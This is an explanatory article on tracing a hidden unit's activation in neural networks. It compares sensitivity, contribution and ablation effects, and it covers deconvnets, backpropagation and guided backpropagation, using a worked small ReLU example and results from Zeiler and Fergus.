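# Tracing a unit's activation back to earlier units with deconvolution and backpropagation

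## What does it mean to say that earlier units determined a unit's activation?

Researchers trace a unit's activation back through a trained neural network to study what the network does with a particular input. They pick one unit (the target unit), run the input through the network, and then send a signal backwards from the target unit into the layers below it. Each earlier unit that the signal reaches gets a score, or attribution, and the scores rank those units by their part in the target unit's response. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this with a deconvolutional network (deconvnet), which runs an image classifier in reverse from a chosen hidden activation. Other methods build on backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training.

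Most published tests of attribution methods use them to explain the network's output. In classification, the target is usually the output unit for the correct class, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. The same arithmetic applies to a hidden unit, but the test results may or may not hold there.

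All of these methods produce numbers, but what the numbers should measure is less obvious. The statement "these earlier units determined that activation" has at least three meanings, which can give very different answers even in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### Units, layers and gradients

A deep neural network is a sequence of layers of units. Each unit computes one number, its activation, from the activations of the layer below. The computation is simple, typically a weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*). Training sets the weights, and many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each sum. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) defines as $f(x) = \max(0, x)$. A ReLU leaves a positive sum unchanged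 and outputs zero otherwise, so a unit is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" if not.

In a convolutional layer, a unit takes input from only a small region of the layer below, such as the nine units illustrated in *A Survey on State-of-the-art Deep Learning Applications and Challenges* (2024). The same set of weights, the filter, slides across the whole layer and produces a grid of outputs called a feature map or channel. "Unit" here means one element of that grid, that is, one channel at one position. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses "neuron" in the same way.

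Max-pooling layers often follow convolutional ones. *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) describes a common form that keeps the largest value in each 2×2 neighbourhood of a feature map, which halves the map's height and width. The layer has no weights to learn. This matters for tracing because, ties aside, three of every four values don't affect later layers.

The gradient of a target unit with respect to an earlier unit is the rate at which the target's activation changes for very small changes in the earlier unit. The chain rule gives this rate for distant layers by multiplying together the rates for the layers in between. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that the derivative of a layer of ReLUs is a diagonal matrix with a one for every unit that is on and a zero for every other unit. The gradient through a whole ReLU network is therefore a product of weight matrices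 with on/off masks between them. The ReLU has a corner where its input is zero, so it has no derivative there, and *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks* (2019) adopts the convention of setting the derivative to zero at that point.

### A small example

In an example network, two earlier units have activations $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$. Three middle units receive input from them, and the target unit $u$ receives input from the middle units. The network has no biases.

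$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2) = 1$$

$$h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1) = 0$$

$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2) = 3$$

$$u = \text{ReLU}(2h_1 + h_2 - 0.5h_3) = \text{ReLU}(2 + 0 - 1.5) = 0.5$$

Which of the middle units determined that $u$ came out at 0.5?

One reading is *sensitivity*, or how much $u$ would change if a middle unit changed by a tiny amount. Since $u$ is on, its gradients with respect to $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the weights, 2, 1 and −0.5. The gradient for $h_2$ is 1 even though $h_2$ is off for this input, because a slight increase in its output would raise $u$ by the same amount.

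Another reading is *contribution*, the share of the value that each middle unit supplied. By this measure $h_2$'s share is zero, because its output of zero added nothing to the sum.

The remaining reading is *causal effect*, or how $u$ would have changed if we had removed the earlier unit or replaced its activation with another value, then recomputed everything above it. Setting an activation to zero or another fixed value is called ablation.

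Sensitivity and contribution are easy to confuse. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car detector. Their sensitivity analysis, which scores pixels by squared gradients, explains what would make an image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car in the first place. They trace an output unit back to input pixels, but the distinction holds between any two layers.

Gradients and contributions can rank inputs in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues give a linear model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into $x_2$. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into $x_1$ and \$1,000 into $x_2$, the first investment accounts for \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second for \$10,000. Both rankings are correct, and an investor would use the gradients to decide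 where to put new money and the contributions to explain the balance.

### One layer back

For a unit's immediate inputs, contribution is easy to compute and there is little to argue about. The value before the ReLU is a sum, each term of the sum is a weight times an activation, and each term belongs to one earlier unit. In the example:

| Middle unit | Weight into $u$ | Activation | Contribution |
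| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | −0.5 | 3 | −1.5 |

The contributions add up to 0.5. They also match the effect of removing a unit, as long as the effect is measured before the ReLU. Removing $h_1$ lowers the sum by 2, and removing $h_3$ raises it by 1.5.

Deleting $h_1$ lowers the sum from 0.5 to −1.5, but the ReLU keeps $u$'s activation from going below zero, so the activation falls by only 0.5. A unit can therefore contribute 2 to the sum but have a much smaller causal effect on the activation. This discrepancy is mild, and anyone who can see the sum can correct for it.

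### Several layers back

The calculation is harder for $a_1$ and $a_2$, because neither connects to $u$ through a single weight. Each reaches $u$ along three paths, one through each middle unit. Ancona and colleagues write the gradient between any two units as a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the derivatives of the nonlinearities along it, so a path through a ReLU that is off contributes zero.

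For $a_1$, the path through $h_1$ contributes $2 \times 1 = 2$, the path through $h_3$ contributes $-0.5 \times 1 = -0.5$, and the path through $h_2$ contributes nothing because $h_2$ is off. The gradient is the sum, 1.5. For $a_2$, the sum is $-2 - 0.5 = -2.5$.

Multiplying by the activations, as before, gives 3 for $a_1$ and −2.5 for $a_2$, which again add up to 0.5. Montavon and colleagues show that such products always sum to the output in ReLU networks without biases. These products seem to show that $a_1$ drives $u$ and $a_2$ holds it back, but the results of the removals contradict this for $a_1$.

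| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $u$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact network | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| $a_1$ set to zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ set to zero | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Setting $a_2$ to zero raises $u$ from 0.5 to 3, a change of 2.5, as expected from the product. Setting $a_1$ to zero leaves $u$ unchanged, even though $a_1$ has the largest positive score.

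The path sum went wrong because $a_1$ affects $u$ through three units, and the sum missed one of them. Removing $a_1$ takes away the 2 that $h_1$ supplied to $u$, but it also lets $h_2$, which $a_1$ was keeping off, switch on and add 1. It also reduces the input to $h_3$, whose contribution to $u$ goes from −1.5 to −0.5, which adds another 1. The path sum included the effect through $h_3$, which stays on throughout, but missed the effect through $h_2$, because $h_2$ was off when the gradient was computed and its path counted as zero.

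If $a_1$ is gradually lowered to zero with $a_2$ fixed at 1, the gradient correctly describes the change in $u$ for only the first sixth of the decrease. At first $u$ falls at a rate of 1.5, matching the gradient. It reaches zero when $a_1$ is about 1.67 and stays there until $a_1$ is about 0.33, then climbs back to 0.5 as $a_1$ falls to zero.

Räuker and colleagues caution that gradient attributions for internal neurons are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind the gradient, and that they cannot directly provide causal explanations. The approximation can hold all the way to zero, as it does for $a_2$, but a gradient computed at one point doesn't show whether it will hold that far.

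### Removal has troubles of its own

On the actual input, $h_1$ was on because of $a_1$, and $u$ was on because of $h_1$, so it would be odd to report that $a_1$ had nothing to do with $u$. This is a reason not to treat causal effect as the real meaning of "determined" and the other two as approximations to it, though that view has some merit, since removal at least involves changing the network and looking at the result.

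Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces this sort of puzzle to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. This dependence is not transitive. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. The chain from $a_1$ through $h_1$ to $u$ has the same structure. Removing $a_1$ turns off $h_1$, and removing $h_1$ turns off $u$, but removing $a_1$ does not affect $u$.

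Mueller cites one set of conditions, from Joseph Halpern's work on causality, that rules such cases out. It holds if the middle unit lies on every path from the earlier unit to the target and the earlier unit can drive the middle unit to any of its values. Individual units in a real network will rarely satisfy this, because one layer of $n$ units in between allows up to $n$ paths, and the number grows exponentially with the distance between the layers.

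The answer also depends on which value replaces the original activation. Setting $a_1$ to 1 instead of 0 deactivates all the middle units except $h_3$, and $u$ drops to zero, so $a_1$ counts as indispensable under that replacement. Mueller considers zero a generally unprincipled choice unless it is the unit's resting value. Alternatives include the unit's average activation and its activation on another input (activation patching). These are closer to values the unit actually takes, though it may never take its average value.

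How much a unit matters also depends on the state of the other units. In the intact example, deleting $h_2$ changes nothing, but once $a_1$ has been deleted, deleting $h_2$ lowers $u$ from 0.5 to zero. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this dependence in a search method for language models that looks for components that become causally important once a given set of others has been removed.

### Compensation in real networks

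The example is contrived, but something similar occurs in trained language models, at least when the target is the model's output. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer (a layer that moves information between positions in a text) causes another attention layer to increase its effect to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concludes that a component's direct effect on the output may therefore be very different from the change that follows knocking it out. The damage to rankings of components is probably limited, because that paper also finds that the repair is usually imperfect, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate seldom hides them. Mistakes are more likely with borderline components.

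How the compensation happens is still in dispute. In the example, $h_2$ switched on and $h_3$ weakened in proportion, which made up for the loss of $a_1$ in two different ways. A single ablation cannot distinguish them, so Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the signal gradually. In four language models that judge statements true or false, they adjusted the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict. The target was again the output, as they measured how much later components contributed to the gap between the right and wrong answers. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably and linearly, and 52 of those already opposed the signal before the adjustment. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the responses at settings between them fairly well ($R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model).

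On this evidence, most compensation looks more like $h_3$ than $h_2$. That would make gradients more useful, since they can reflect a proportional response but miss a unit that is off. I would not rely too heavily on this evidence, though.

The relationships are linear only within the range of naturally occurring activations, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their links to words about truth and falsity were easy to interpret. The proportions may therefore not hold elsewhere.

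### Why the choice of target matters

Whether a unit counts as a cause also depends on the effect under study. Mueller illustrates this with Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had mapped the parts of the model that help it continue a numbered list, identifying them by their effect on the model's preference between two possible next words. The map used learned features, which are directions in the model's activations, instead of raw units. It included a feature in layer 3 for continuing sequences, but nothing in the map fed into that feature.

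Mueller reran the method and changed only the target, from the output to the activation of the layer 3 feature. This revealed a chain of earlier features. Some responded to particular numbers, features a layer up responded to sequences of numbers, and features above those responded to increasing sequences. The original map had left out features and connections of this kind because it kept only what measurably affected the output. This is a single case with hand-written feature labels, and Mueller calls it an anecdote, but it shows that a list of units that matter to the output can omit units that explain a hidden activation.

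## How does a deconvolutional network trace a unit back?

A deconvnet can start from any hidden unit, so it avoids the omissions that Mueller found in a map built around the output. Deconvnets were first used to learn from unlabelled images, and some of their odder backward rules date from then.

### Origins as a learning method

Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010), described a network that runs in the opposite direction to a convolutional one. A deconvolutional layer treats the image $y$ as a sum of feature maps $z_k$, each convolved with a learned filter $f_k$:

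$$y = \sum_k z_k * f_k$$

Many sets of feature maps would satisfy this equation. For each image, an optimisation procedure searches for a set that rebuilds the image closely and whose entries are mostly at or near zero.

This first version had no pooling. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max-pooling between the layers and recorded where each maximum came from. These records are the pooling switches. Unpooling puts each pooled value back at its recorded position and fills the rest of the region with zeros. The feature maps $z_l$ of layer $l$ then rebuild the image through alternating filtering ($F$) and unpooling ($U$):

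$$\hat{y} = F_1 U_1 F_2 U_2 \cdots F_l z_l$$

Once the switches are fixed, every step is linear, so the rebuilt image is a sum of pieces, one for each active unit in layer $l$. To see one unit's piece, one sets the other units to zero and runs the chain. Zeiler and colleagues did this for single fourth-layer activations. They also selected 5 active units in layer 3, 25 in layer 2 and 125 in layer 1, conditional on the activations above them. This is close to tracing a unit back to earlier units.

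Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus then applied the deconvnet to networks trained to classify images, first briefly in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013) and later at length in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. In this use, the deconvnet is not trained and reuses the classifier's weights.

The 2011 model was trained to reproduce the image through its downward pass. A classifier is not trained to do this, so running its filters in reverse is not guaranteed to recover the activity in the layer below. The 2013 preprint describes this step as inverting the filtering, while the 2014 conference version describes it as approximately inverting the filtering.

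### The backward pass

For a chosen unit and image, the procedure is:

1. Run the image forward through the classifier and record the switches at each max-pooling layer.
2. Keep the target unit's activation and set every other activation in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool, by moving each value to the position recorded in its switch.
4. Rectify, by setting negative values to zero.
5. Filter with the transposed weights. If a weight carried an earlier unit's activation up to a later unit, the same weight now carries the later unit's signal down to the earlier one.
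6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below.

If $s_l$ is the signal at layer $l$, one round of this is

$$s_{l-1} = F_l^{\top}\,\text{ReLU}(U_l s_l)$$

Suppose a 2×2 pooling region contains the activations 0.3, 2.1, 0 and 0.7. The forward pass keeps only 2.1. If the pooled unit later receives a signal of 1.5 from above, unpooling sends all of it to the unit that output 2.1 and sends zero to the other three, which had no effect on the pooled value. Layers without pooling skip the unpooling step.

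The switches hold much of the spatial detail. Zeiler and colleagues tested this in the 2011 model by replacing the recorded positions. Spreading each value evenly over its region blurred the reconstructions, and placing it at the centre made them jitter. Zeiler and Fergus ran a similar test on a trained classifier, projecting whole third-layer feature maps instead of a single unit. Zeiler (2014), in *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, reports that choosing the pooling positions uniformly at random destroyed almost all the structure in the picture of a horse. Since the switches come from the image, a projection may resemble the image for reasons that have little to do with the chosen unit. This problem is discussed in the section on whether the result describes the unit.

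The rectification step keeps the reconstruction of a ReLU's activation from being negative, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Zeiler and Fergus also tried blocking the signal at units that had been off in the forward pass, but the pictures were significantly less clear. Clarity is a reasonable basis for choosing a visualization method but a weak one for choosing a method to rank units, since a method that produces clear pictures can still assign credit to the wrong units.

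Rectification also removes the additivity of the 2011 model. The projections of two units no longer sum to the projection of both together, so one cannot explain a layer by adding single-unit results. The 2014 version notes a related limitation, that the method shows one activation at a time and not the joint activity of a layer.

### Stopping before the pixels

Each round of unpooling, rectifying and filtering estimates the activity in the layer beneath, so one can stop at any earlier layer and read the signal there as scores for its units. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) describes deconvolutional methods in general as starting with the activation of interest, computing the contribution of each unit in the next lower layer, and repeating this layer by layer.

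In 2011, Zeiler and colleagues stopped the projection at the first-layer feature maps and used the results for classification. They projected down each of the 50 strongest fourth-layer activations for each image, then gave the results to a separate classifier. Accuracy on Caltech-101, an object recognition dataset, was 69.8%, compared with 67.8% using the ordinary first-layer activations. The gain is modest, given margins of error of ±1.2 points. The signal at a hidden layer did at least hold usable information, though in a model trained to reconstruct its input. For a network trained to classify images, Zeiler and Fergus projected activations down to pixels and did not publish rankings of the units in between.

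### The small example again

In the example network from the previous section, the target unit $u$ has an activation of 0.5. Starting with a signal of 1 instead makes the numbers easier to follow and does not affect the ranking, because doubling the starting signal doubles every score. The network has no pooling, so each round consists of rectifying and filtering.

The starting signal is positive and passes the first rectification. The weights into $u$ then carry it down to the middle units as 2 for $h_1$, 1 for $h_2$ and −0.5 for $h_3$. Rectification turns these into 2, 1 and 0, and the next filtering step gives

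$$a_1: \quad 2 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) + 0 \times 1 = 1$$

$$a_2: \quad 2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = -1$$

If there were another layer below, the next rectification would set the score for $a_2$ to zero. The table shows the rectified scores alongside two measures from the previous section.

| Earlier unit | Deconvnet score | Gradient times activation | Change in $u$ when set to zero |
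| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$ | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_3$ | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| $a_1$ | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | −2.5 | +2.5 |

The deconvnet correctly ranks $h_1$ first among the middle units. But it also gives $h_2$ half the score of $h_1$, even though $h_2$ was off and contributed nothing, because the backward pass uses the weight from $h_2$ to $u$ whether or not $h_2$ was active. The signal at $h_2$ then passes down to $a_1$ through a weight of −1, which wrongly lowers the score for $a_1$ from 2 to 1.

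The deconvnet gives inhibitory units a score of zero. $h_3$ lowers $u$ by 1.5 but scores zero, and so does $a_2$, even though removing it changes $u$ more than any other removal in the table. A zero can therefore mean either that a unit had no influence or that it had a strong negative one. Reading the signal at an intermediate layer before rectification recovers the −0.5 for $h_3$, but rectification still stops the negative signal from going further down.

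Zeiler and Fergus write that a projection shows structures weighted by their contribution to the activation. This is false in the example, in the sense of "contribution" used here, because the calculation never uses the activations of the middle units. The scores would be the same for any input that turned $u$ on. Max-pooling adds some information about the input, because the signal then goes only to the largest activation in each region, and that unit is off only if the whole region is off. Networks without pooling don't provide even this information, and a later section covers how well the method works on them.

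### What the projections showed

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer classifier on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They based it on the network that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had used to set the record on the 2012 ImageNet benchmark. Every unit they traced back was a hidden unit.

Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected a set of feature maps. For each map, they found the nine strongest activations across the validation images, projected each one separately, and printed the projections next to the image patches that had caused the activations. In one fifth-layer map, the nine patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed grass in the background rather than the objects in front.

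The features became more complex in higher layers. Layer 2 maps responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 maps to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 maps responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 maps to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses. Projections made during training also showed that the lower layers settled within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

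People based these descriptions on pictures of the strongest responses, so the descriptions are little help in explaining what makes a unit respond moderately. Moderate responses are more common among the particular activations that people want to explain.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find faults in Krizhevsky's design. The first-layer filters covered very high and very low spatial frequencies but few in the middle. The second-layer projections contained aliasing artefacts, false patterns that come from sampling an image too coarsely. These arose because the first-layer filters moved four pixels at a time, a stride of 4. Zeiler and Fergus cut the filters from 11×11 pixels to 7×7 and the stride to 2, and the artefacts went away.

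Classification also improved. The errors below are for single networks on the validation images. A top-5 error means the correct class was not among the network's five most probable answers. The third row, from Zeiler's thesis, is for a network with the old filters but wider middle layers.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication of Krizhevsky's network | 40.5% | 18.1% |
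| 7×7 filters, stride 2 | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| 11×11 filters, stride 4, wider layers 3–5 | 38.3% | 16.4% |
| 7×7 filters, stride 2, wider layers 3–5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

The redesign lowered top-1 error by about two points, but so did widening three layers, a change that didn't rely on the deconvnet. The first-layer fault is also visible without a deconvnet, because first-layer filters act directly on pixels and can be displayed as images. The second-layer artefacts are better evidence for the method, since they led to a specific and correct diagnosis. Even so, they show only that the projections can expose a flaw in a layer, which is much easier than ranking the units behind one activation.

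### The occlusion check

Zeiler and Fergus tested the projections against the network's behaviour. They slid a grey square across an image, ran the classifier at each position and recorded the activity of the fifth-layer feature map that responded most strongly to the uncovered image. They were therefore testing a hidden layer, but they summed the activity over the whole map instead of measuring a single unit. When the square covered the region shown in the projection, the map's activity dropped sharply. Zeiler and Fergus took this as validation of their other projections too.

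They published three such examples, and recorded the probability of the correct class in the same runs. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to the dog's face, and covering the face also lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". In the other two images, the strongest map and the classifier's output depended on different parts of the picture. For a car, the map responded to text on the bodywork, while the output was most sensitive to the wheel. For an Afghan hound with people, the map responded to faces, while the output depended on the dog. Explaining the strongest map's response in these two images would have been a poor explanation of the classification, and vice versa.

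The check provides decent evidence that the projection falls on a part of the image that the feature map's activation depends on. But it covers only three images, and a fairly crude method could pass it. Based on the published filter sizes and strides, a fifth-layer unit receives input from a patch of at most 139×139 pixels in a 224×224 image, so its projection has to fall in roughly the right area whatever the backward rules are.

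Replacing pixels with a grey square also raises the replacement-value problem from the previous section, because the square itself can affect the network. Grün and colleagues point out that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a uniform patch can have unpredictable effects. They also found that the colour of the patch changed which features appeared important.

The check does not test the units between the image and the target. Covering part of an image changes units in every layer at once, so a drop in the target's activity cannot show which of them mattered. The small network would pass the same test even though the deconvnet credited the silent $h_2$ and ignored the inhibiting $h_3$. Setting $a_1$ and $a_2$ both to zero, the equivalent of covering the whole image, takes $u$ from 0.5 to zero, as a deconvnet user would expect. Testing the ranking would require changing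 the intermediate units themselves and comparing the effects on the target with the scores. Zeiler and Fergus ran what they call an ablation study, but it removed entire layers, retrained the network each time and measured classification error.

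## How does backpropagation differ from deconvolution, and what does guided backpropagation add?

In the small network, the deconvnet assigned credit to the inactive unit $h_2$ because its backward pass doesn't account for whether a unit was active. Backpropagation does, but the two procedures are otherwise nearly identical. Guided backpropagation applies the rules of both. All three methods can start from any hidden unit and score every unit beneath it.

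### The gradient in one backward pass

The Jacobian of layer $k$, written $J_k$, is a matrix of rates of change. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which unit $i$ of the layer changes with unit $j$ of the layer below. By the chain rule, the gradient of a target unit $u$ in layer $L$ with respect to all the activations $a^{(l)}$ of an earlier layer is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a^{(l)}} = e_u^{\top} J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_{l+1}$$

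where $e_u$ has a 1 in the position of $u$ and zeros everywhere else. For the small network this comes to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The middle row of the second matrix is zero because $h_2$ was off, and the result matches the path sums from the first section.

Multiplying from the left takes less computation because each step multiplies a vector by a matrix instead of multiplying two matrices, as *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) explains. This procedure is called reverse-mode automatic differentiation. According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), setting the starting signal to 1 for one output and 0 for the rest yields the gradients of that output with respect to all the inputs. The deconvnet similarly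 zeroes every activation in the layer except the target's.

A single backward pass therefore computes gradients for every earlier unit, including those in the layers between the target and the input. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) reports that this typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function once. Ablating a layer of 100,000 units one at a time would take 100,000 forward passes. The backward pass needs more memory, however, because the computer has to store intermediate values from the forward pass.

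### Comparing the two methods layer by layer

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* how close the deconvnet is to this procedure. In their experiments they explained class scores, but their argument applies to the activity $f$ of any neuron. They consider the three main layer types of a convolutional network in turn.

A convolutional layer computes $X_{n+1} = X_n \star K_n$, where $\star$ stands for convolution and $K_n$ is the filter. To get the gradient for the layer's input, backpropagation convolves the signal from above with the flipped filter $\widehat{K}_n$:

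$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_n} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{n+1}} \star \widehat{K}_n$$

The deconvnet performs exactly this operation on its own signal. It is the transposed filtering of the previous section.

The two methods also handle max-pooling layers in the same way. The derivative of a pooling region's output is 1 with respect to the largest input and 0 with respect to the others, so backpropagation, like the deconvnet, sends the whole signal to the position recorded in the pooling switch.

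The methods differ at the ReLU. Backpropagation lets the signal through if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. The deconvnet lets it through if the signal itself is positive.

Simonyan and colleagues conclude that, apart from the ReLU, a deconvnet reconstruction is equivalent to the gradient. They also call gradient-based visualization a generalization of the deconvnet because it works for units in any layer, not only convolutional ones. The ReLU exception is large because many convolutional networks have a ReLU after almost every layer, and the two signals can differ more with each layer they pass back through.

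### Three rules for the ReLU

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) proposed guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal if either backpropagation or deconvolution would block it. Let $z$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, $s$ the signal arriving from above, and $s'$ the signal passed down. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

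$$\text{Backpropagation:} \quad s' = \mathbb{1}[z > 0]\; s$$

$$\text{Deconvnet:} \quad s' = \mathbb{1}[s > 0]\; s$$

$$\text{Guided backpropagation:} \quad s' = \mathbb{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbb{1}[s > 0]\; s$$

There are four possible combinations of signs, and the middle units of the small network provide examples of three of them.

| Forward input $z$ | Signal $s$ | Example | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
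| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | $h_1$ | passes | passes | passes |
| Positive | Negative | $h_3$ | passes | blocks | blocks |
| Negative | Positive | $h_2$ | blocks | passes | blocks |
| Negative | Negative | none | blocks | blocks | blocks |

Descriptions of these methods are often imprecise about the third row. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as using the forward activations and suppressing negative gradients. This is correct for guided backpropagation, but the deconvnet's ReLU rule doesn't use the forward activations.

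### Why only backpropagation gives a derivative

The slope of a ReLU is 1 or 0, depending only on its input and not on what the layers above do with its output. Backpropagation multiplies the backward signal by this slope. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation multiply the signal by a number that depends on the signal itself, which in turn depends on the target and all the weights in between. Springenberg and colleagues note that the results of these two rules are "imputed" versions of the gradient, not true gradients.

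In this example, only the gradient matches the effect of a small change in $a_1$ on $u$. Raising $a_1$ from 2 to 2.1 raises $h_1$ to 1.1 and $h_3$ to 3.1, leaves $h_2$ off, and raises $u$ from 0.5 to 0.65. The rise of 0.15 in $u$ is 1.5 times the change in $a_1$, which equals the gradient. Guided backpropagation gives $a_1$ a score of 2 and the deconvnet gives it a score of 1, which would imply rises in $u$ of 0.2 and 0.1.

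Those scores are correct for slightly different networks. If $h_3$ stayed fixed at 3 while $a_1$ rose to 2.1, $u$ would rise by 0.2. For a given target and input, guided backpropagation computes the gradient of a network in which every unit with a negative signal is frozen at its current activation. The deconvnet also freezes those units, but it treats any other unit that is off as if it had no ReLU and could go negative.

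Backpropagation gives the same information if we reverse the sign of the target, because the derivative of $-u$ is the derivative of $u$ with its sign flipped. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation don't have this symmetry. If we start with a signal of −1 at the sum that feeds $u$'s ReLU, guided backpropagation blocks the signal at $h_1$ and $h_2$ but passes 0.5 through $h_3$, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ each get a score of 0.5. A second run on the negated target can therefore recover inhibitory routes that the first run discarded. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first happens to give the exact gradient here, but this generally fails when the signal has to cross several layers of ReLUs.

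### The example under all three rules

With a starting signal of 1 at $u$, all three methods give each middle unit a score equal to its weight into $u$. The choice of method therefore affects the scores of a unit's immediate inputs only after the signal passes back through those inputs' ReLUs.

| Signal | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $h_1$, after its ReLU | 2 | 2 | 2 |
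| $h_2$, after its ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $h_3$, after its ReLU | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| $a_2$ | −2.5 | −1 | −2 |

If there were more layers below, backpropagation would pass the −2.5 at $a_2$ down to them, because $a_2$ is on. Guided backpropagation, like the deconvnet, would set the −2.5 to zero because it is negative, so the trace would leave out everything that acts on $u$ only through $a_2$.

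Guided backpropagation corrects the deconvnet's mistake about $h_2$, but its scores for $a_1$ and $a_2$ are not much better at predicting the effect of removing each unit. Only removing $a_2$ changes $u$, yet guided backpropagation and the deconvnet each give the two units scores of equal size. The gradient is larger in size for $a_2$ than for $a_1$, but whether it ranks them correctly depends on how the sign is treated. Ranking by absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did for pixels, would put $a_2$ first, while sorting from most positive to most negative would put it last.

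Backpropagation leaves out the route through $h_2$, as the path sum did. The deconvnet includes that route but treats it as already active, which is no more accurate than leaving it out.

### The loss of inhibition

Guided backpropagation loses inhibition, like the deconvnet. This is the more serious loss for explaining why an activation has a particular value. A trace that leaves out $h_3$ accounts for a value of 2 at $u$ instead of the actual 0.5.

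Discarding negative signals also removes some excitatory effects. Suppose a third earlier unit, $a_3$, fed only $h_3$, with a weight of −1. A slight increase in $a_3$ would lower $h_3$ and so raise $u$, and the gradient for $a_3$ would be $-0.5 \times -1 = 0.5$. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation would both give $a_3$ zero, because they set the negative signal at $h_3$ to zero. A unit that raises the target's activation by suppressing an inhibitor can therefore be missing from the ranking.

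The gradient keeps both kinds of influence. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proves that the gradient of a ReLU network's output is the difference between two non-negative totals, one for paths that raise the output and one for paths that lower it. A path with two negative weights counts as raising it. In the small network, the two totals are 2 and 0.5 for $a_1$, and 0 and 2.5 for $a_2$. The gradient gives only their difference, so a score near zero may come from two large influences that cancel.

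*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes the deconvnet and guided backpropagation as counteracting the effects of negative weights. This is roughly right, but the rules act on the total signal at a unit, not on individual weights. If a unit inhibits the target along one path but excites it more strongly along another, its total is positive and its signal passes. A negative weight in the last step still produces a negative score, such as the −2 for $a_2$.

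### Why discard negative signals on purpose?

Springenberg and colleagues wanted to visualize a network without max-pooling layers, but the deconvnet did not produce recognizable pictures for its higher layers. They explain that they added the extra mask because negative gradients correspond to neurons that decrease the activation of the unit being visualized. Blocking those signals leaves the parts of the image that excite the unit. The forward mask ties the result to the particular image, as the pooling switches do in a deconvnet.

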